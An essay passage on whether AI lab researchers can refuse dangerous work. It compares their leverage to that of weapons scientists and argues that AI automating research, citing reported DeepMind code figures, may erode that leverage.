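People who work for a company have some advantages over those who work for a wartime state. A laboratory cannot imprison a researcher who resigns, and a rival or a university will usually hire her. She can also talk about more of what she knows, though not all of it. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, and it stopped only after journalists found out. But companies also have investors. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3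 trillion, and its new shareholders did not invest in the hope that it would pause its work. Its staff also cannot say, as Brown said of Livermore, that an elected legislature set their task.

The greatest difference, researchers' bargaining power, may be temporary. AI companies have competed so hard for researchers that a threat to leave carries weight. Amodei's method of improving his rivals depends on this, because they listen to recruits only while they need them. AI that does research could remove that need.

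According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure doesn't show how many programmers the company needs, because each change may take much less human work than before. Suppose that 100 changes used to take eight hours of human work each. If 88 of them now take an hour of steering and the other 12 take none, the total falls from 800 hours to 88, and the company could make the same changes without most of its programmers.

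Companies have mostly used the extra capacity to do more work, and have not yet needed fewer people. The few who decide what to try next may even become harder to replace, like the fifty or so bomb designers of the late 1980s. A small group can agree to refuse more easily than a thousand people can, but a company can also choose the members of a small group carefully and pay them enough to stay. Hashim and colleagues describe new evidence that AI is greatly accelerating research at Anthropic, and less dramatic evidence from OpenAI. They say that some people expect AI to train its own successors without help as early as next summer. If that forecast is right, staff waiting for clearer proof of danger before they refuse may get it when the company no longer needs them.
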